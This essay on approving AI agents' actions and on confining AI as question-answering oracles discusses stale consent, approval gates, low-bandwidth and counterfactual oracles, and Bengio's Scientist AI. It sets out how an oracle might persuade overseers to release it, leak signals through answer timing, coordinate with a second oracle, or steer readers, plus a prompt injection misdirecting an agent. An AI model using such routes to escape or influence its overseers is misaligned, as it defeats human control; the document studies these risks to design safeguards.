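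Even an exact record of what the person approved can go out of date before the agent acts. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz for one student. The teacher approves a record that lists the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It also lists two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't yet published. If either has changed by the time the agent acts, the teacher's approval was for a situation that no longer exists.

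*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem *stale consent*. Suppose a user approves an email to "project-team", and an outside contractor joins that mailing list before the email goes out. The agent sends the message she approved, with the same recipient field, but it reaches somebody she didn't expect. A check on the text of the tool call can't detect this. The paper proposes rehearsing the action first and attaching the approval to its effect, which here would mean the actual addresses. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the approval also depends on the current state of the business data. If someone approves payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. With stricter matching, people have to approve the same thing again more often because of harmless changes.

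### Drafting a change and committing it

The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a design for network and server operations that Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes as a propose-commit split. The language model may read logs, gather evidence and draft a change, but it can't write to live systems. Its draft goes to a gate that it doesn't control. The gate runs automatic checks, asks a person to approve changes that could do widespread damage, and applies the change in stages so that operators can undo it.

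The draft is usually a diff, which lists the lines to remove from a configuration and the lines to add. This makes a trusted display fairly simple, because the reviewer can read the same text that the gate applies. CaMeL makes a similar division by having an interpreter, not the model, call the tools. But a diff is finished before anyone approves it, while a CaMeL plan is a program whose effects depend on data it fetches as it runs.

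Hostile text in support tickets, logs or written procedures can still shape the draft, but the attack succeeds only if the draft then passes the gate and perhaps a person's review. It is hard to say how often that would happen. According to Help Net Security, the survey found that most current benchmarks don't report how often agents violate such gates, how they behave under hostile input, or whether rollbacks complete.

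A reviewer can also refuse a draft without consequence, but other ways of intervening can cause problems. For example, an operator who interrupts an agent halfway through changing twenty servers may leave ten changed and ten unchanged.

### Asking less often

Approvals take time and attention. Emily's customer review is tomorrow, and the person who could approve her request is out. Such delays put pressure on people to lend an assistant an administrator's account. Asking about every action produces long runs of harmless prompts, and Anthropic's testers seemed to become less careful during these runs.

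The payment regulation allows exemptions that work as narrow standing grants, each permitting later payments without a new code. In its consolidated text of September 2023, they include:

| Exemption | What is fixed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | the payee, from a list the payer made | the amount and the date |
| Recurring payment | the amount and the payee | the later payments in the series |
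| Small remote payment | a maximum of 30 euros each, with a running limit | the payee |

Adding someone to the list of trusted payees requires a full check, so software that can start payments can't add a thief on its own. It could still overpay a payee already on the list, because this exemption sets no limit on the amount. Small payments can go to anyone without a new check until the earlier ones since the last full check total more than 100 euros or number more than five, depending on which limit the payment company applies. Either way, these small payments add up to less than 200 euros between full checks.

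Agent software often offers a cruder approval. An "always allow" button beside one email may cover every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. A version modelled on trusted payees would list the allowed recipients and the folder from which the agent may attach files, and would require a new approval for anything else.

Another approach is to let the agent work freely where mistakes do little harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can read logs and change files inside the user's own project without asking. They need approval to write anywhere else. They also need it to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding tools Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code in its sandboxed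 form similarly ask only when an operation would leave the sandbox. The person then sees fewer requests, and they are more likely to matter.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions by risk. Routine, reversible actions go ahead and leave a log entry. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and a short period, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Irreversible or expensive actions wait for the user's approval. The cancellation period avoids most of the delay of waiting for approval, but silence counts as consent, so the period protects only users who are watching.

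The guide also suggests letting software learn from the user, so that if she always approves web searches, it stops asking about them. That is probably harmless for web searches. But if the software did this more widely, it would stop asking a user who approves everything without reading it, and would gain standing permission only because she wasn't paying attention.

### A harmful action, truthfully displayed

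A bound approval proves that a person agreed to this action and no other, but she may have been wrong to agree. If an AI has convinced Alice that a thief is a good plumber, her screen will correctly show the thief's name and 300 euros, her code will be valid and the bank will pay. The accounts clerk who believes an AI's false verdict on an invoice is in the same position. Weng compares the protected display to a hardware wallet, a device for approving cryptocurrency payments, which guarantees that the owner sees the true transaction but not that she understands it.

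The doubtful part of a request is often its reason, which is not part of the action. A reviewer can easily read a one-line diff that opens a port in a firewall, but may have only the AI's word that a monitoring supplier needs that port. Weng would display the agent's explanation and label it as untrusted. The label is accurate, but a reviewer who has no other explanation will probably rely on this one.

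Harm can also come from a series of actions that look acceptable one by one. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note misdirect the agent, which later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right, and sending a report is part of the job. Nothing in the request shows that sending this file would break the user's instruction, so showing the request accurately wouldn't help the user.

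The paper proposes keeping a trusted record of what the tools did and which files came from which, and showing the user the combined effect next to her original instruction. This provenance tracking would let her see, for instance, that the report draws on individual invoices before she approves sending it. But the display becomes longer and depends on more interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that a summary of consequences has its own risks.

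For actions where a wrong yes would be very costly, an organisation can require a second person's approval. How much this adds depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%, since

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

If two approvers read the same AI-written summary, their mistakes will be related, so adding the second approver helps less. Each may also read less carefully because the other will look too. A second approver adds delay, which is why Emily's assistant can offer a backup approver if company policy names one. The most useful second approver has information that neither the AI nor the first person supplied. For example, the dashboard's owner may know that Emily stopped working for that customer last month.

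## Does an AI that only gives answers avoid the problem?

Emily's assistant can submit a request and the network model can send a draft to a gate, so in both designs a person's approval triggers software. A stricter design removes that connection by giving the AI no tools, accounts or network access. The AI can only display text in answer to a question. Writers on AI safety usually call such a system an oracle.

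### What an oracle can cause

An oracle's row in the access matrix is nearly empty, because it may only read the question and write to one screen. If the software around it has no faults, it is as confined as Cassie's calculator, which had no way to send Max a message. But Cassie bought the calculator so that she could act on what it displays. If Max had built in an error that made her savings look larger, she might spend money she doesn't have, even though the calculator can't access her bank account.

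So the oracle has almost no permissions, but its authority depends on what its readers do, and confining the oracle does not restrict its readers.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is perfectly confined but far more intelligent than its users, and at least one answer it could give would lead them to release it. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing its supervisor, to let it out. The person playing the oracle succeeded surprisingly often, though no real AI was involved.

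An oracle and a willing user can also act together without any trickery. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and carry out each answer. If the user also includes the result of each action in the next question, the two are running the same loop as an AI agent, with the user in place of the host program.

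### The case for keeping a person in between

Holden Karnofsky has argued that an AI which only gives answers could be nearly as useful as an agent and much safer. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues the opposite, quotes him at length. An agent works out which action would score best and carries it out. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect trickery, because no step in the program maximises anything by influencing the driver.

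Having a person act on the AI's answer also helps when the answer is wrong by accident. Suppose an AI mistakes every invoice from one forger for a genuine one, and the warehouse notices the missing goods after two days. A clerk who pays 60 invoices a day will have paid at most 120 of the forged ones, but an AI agent with her login could have paid thousands. The company can also ask the clerk what she saw and why she paid, and because her job depends on her answer, she has a reason to check the invoices.

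Although each reader acts slowly, a popular assistant can give the same bad answer to a million people on the same day. Branwen points out that Google Maps changes traffic without controlling any traffic lights, because so many drivers follow its directions. Each driver freely takes the quickest route offered, and a careful check would not stop any of them, but together they can make an area's roads worse for everyone. Residents of Los Angeles and other places have complained of this.

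Branwen also warns that the more people use and trust an AI, the less they check its answers. The testers who approved more dangerous commands as a session went on fit this pattern. People may also lose the skill to check, as drivers who rely on directions forget the roads. The clerk's signature then means less, because she is taking responsibility for payments she couldn't judge.

Limiting an AI to giving answers protects people more when they can check an answer more easily than they could have found it. Scheduling 200 exams without clashes is hard, but anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes. If the AI predicts which of ten research projects will succeed, nobody can check the prediction until years later, so having a person act on it adds delay but little protection.

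### The pressure to remove the person

The delay also costs money. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Branwen applies to people who oversee software. If an AI judges an invoice in two seconds and the clerk spends two minutes checking it, a faster AI saves at most two seconds, but removing the clerk makes the process 61 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the clerk's check takes up a larger share of the total time.

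Branwen's clearest example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

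Chess makes removing the person look easier than it is elsewhere. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the result is known within hours, so players could see when their own choices had started to do harm. A company that stops checking invoices sees the time saved in the first week but may not discover a fraud until a year later. In cases like this, the pressure to remove the person is stronger than the evidence justifies. Before making an automatic check the default, Anthropic at least measured how often people caught dangerous commands.

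An AI that only gives answers can also advise its user to let it act. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an internet forum, considers an AI asked for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its user controls, which include the AI itself. If a company asks how to pay its suppliers faster, the best answer may be to let the AI pay them, and the AI can say so without deceiving anyone.

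Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this process. European payment law, for example, requires the payer's own code for many transfers. Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers than oracles, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run learns more from the same resources. If so, an organisation that insists on an oracle gives up some quality as well as speed.

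### A menu of vetted answers

A designer can limit what the oracle writes instead of relying on readers to check it. In the simplest version, people list the acceptable answers beforehand, and the oracle can only pick one. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle.

When an AI can answer only by choosing from a menu of N options, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in one yes or no. With 16 options, four yes-or-no questions can identify the choice, so an answer carries at most 4 bits, which is too few for a persuasive story or a hidden computer program. A message of 500 characters, each drawn from a set of 64, can carry 3,000 bits.

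The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do, since a single "yes" can start an evacuation. How well a fixed menu of allowed answers limits harm depends on how carefully the items are vetted. The most harm one answer can do is the damage a reader would cause by acting on the most dangerous item if the oracle gave it at the wrong moment.

A fixed menu of answers resembles a list of capabilities. A program can use only the references it holds, and an oracle can give only the answers on its menu, however clever either is. But the kernel limits what a program can do with a capability to a file, while a menu item is only text, and its effect depends on what the reader does. Whoever vets "reorder the usual amount" must know what the warehouse will do on reading it. The guarantee is therefore a behavioural bound, which holds only if the reader behaves as expected.

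Limiting the AI to a short menu of answers may achieve little, as the clerk's case shows. If the AI can answer only "genuine" or "forged", each answer carries one bit, but a false "genuine" can still cost the company 50,000 euros. Both answers are harmless in the right circumstances, so vetting them in advance doesn't help unless the clerk's limit is also low.

The bound also assumes that the oracle can vary its output only by choosing from the menu. If readers can tell which second of a minute the answer appears in, a menu of 16 options allows 16 × 60 = 960 distinguishable signals, or nearly 10 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time prevents this. A refusal to answer also carries information, so it must be counted as one of the options.

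A harder problem is that answers that are each safe can add up to harm. Ten answers from a menu of 16 carry up to 40 bits and can form about 1.1 trillion different sequences, and nobody has vetted more than a few of them. Suppose an oracle advises a hospital each week to cut its order of a medicine by 5%, keep it the same or raise it by 5%. No single cut matters much, but after 30 in a row the hospital is ordering 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the original amount. A rule that orders may never fall below 80% of last year's would prevent this, but it limits the hospital's actions rather than the oracle's answers.

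Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a version of the problem with two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The designers can avoid this by checking and scoring each part before asking for the next, but this works only for questions that divide into parts people can check separately.

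For the same reason, the oracle's training must reward each answer on its own. Otherwise, the oracle's best strategy may be to give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release.

A menu also leaves the oracle with a reason to influence events. In one of their examples, the oracle picks from a list of companies, and its reward depends on how well the chosen company's shares do over the next week. If investors follow the oracle, it may get the most reward by naming the company whose share price its announcement will push up. They therefore recommend asking only questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which option is best. This restriction and the menu together exclude much of what people want from an AI, including explanations, new designs, computer code and any option the menu's writers didn't think of.

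### An oracle rewarded only for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of the answer and instead removes the reward for influencing readers. It works like this:

1. People ask about a quantity F that a machine can later measure, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with some small probability, say one in a hundred.
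4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits, measures F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². Its average value is

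−(variance of F) − (average of F − o)²

with both quantities taken over the cases with an erasure. The oracle can't change the variance, because in those cases nobody has read its answer. It therefore does best by making o equal to the average of F. An answer that tricks a reader into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network and 26 fictional companies to test how people's reactions to a prediction affect its accuracy. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of the fixed amount plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unseen predictions but not for published ones.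 A network trained to be right about published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would have made it true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

The counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody hears the prediction. This is useful for warnings, which people hope to prove wrong by acting on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) separates self-fulfilling prophecies, which designers usually want to avoid, from predictions of risk that should become self-negating. In its variant of the oracle, answers are erased only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so real users always get them.

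The design assumes that the scoring system can't be manipulated and that nobody reads an erased answer. It also rules out putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then be a prediction of a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about 100 questions for each one it learns from.

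A company could adapt the method for its invoices. For one invoice in a hundred, chosen at random, it would hide the AI's verdict, have an auditor count the delivered goods, and score the verdict against the result. Calling a forged invoice genuine would then never raise the AI's score. But a forger could still deceive the AI, and the clerk would act on the error.

Many useful questions don't fit this setup. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased. The setup also excludes questions about what will happen once people follow the AI's advice, because the AI is scored only when nobody receives it.

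### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues identified three things that make an AI a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to act, and goals. The design they proposed, Scientist AI, is meant to keep the intelligence but have very few ways to act and no goals. They acknowledge that an AI that only answers questions still influences the world through its users, and that even a reward for long-term accuracy could be dangerous, because one way to predict the world better is to make it more predictable.

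According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such an alternative. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and gives the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05.

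*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Predictor should be trained. Software first sorts the training data into facts, such as measurements and proofs, and records of what somebody said. A thief's email would enter as "someone wrote that the supplier has changed banks", which leaves open whether the supplier really has. The Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from this fixed collection. Nothing that happens after it releases an answer affects its training, so it gets no reward for answers that steer people. The counterfactual oracle does learn from later events, but only when nobody has read its answer.

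The Predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, and a surrounding program uses these forecasts as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm the designers have listed. It compares that with the chance if it releases nothing, because some harms are likely whether or not the AI answers, and returns "noprediction" instead of the 55%.

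Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. By "dangerous" they mean one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. The theorem states that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all the Predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

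The proof takes a few lines, but the argument depends mainly on the claim that C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which takes 10,000 errors. They suppose that 1% of Predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, since one mistaken belief about how manipulation works could produce all 10,000 errors. They also say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

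The argument leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and hostile queries. It also requires a separate check that many acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, the same problem the menu has. It assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which is wrong when a doctor needs an answer tonight. Bengio and colleagues leave testing to future work, and the step that sorts facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. The research LawZero lists on its website consists of proposals and experiments on existing language models, and doesn't include a trained Predictor.

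Scientist AI also accepts requests on more topics than the other designs, but it accepts fewer kinds of request. It can estimate whether a plan will work, but someone or something else has to propose the plan. Bengio and colleagues assign that job to a surrounding program whose rules people can inspect, and they don't claim to have shown that an agent built this way is safe. *AI Safety* (2026), which approaches the question from engineering, similarly treats the Predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

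Even a perfectly honest Predictor would leave the clerk with a decision. If it rates 1,000 invoices as 97% likely to be genuine and its probabilities are accurate, about 30 of them will be fake. The company has to set the probability above which she pays, and the number then has the same effect on the payment as the one-word verdict.
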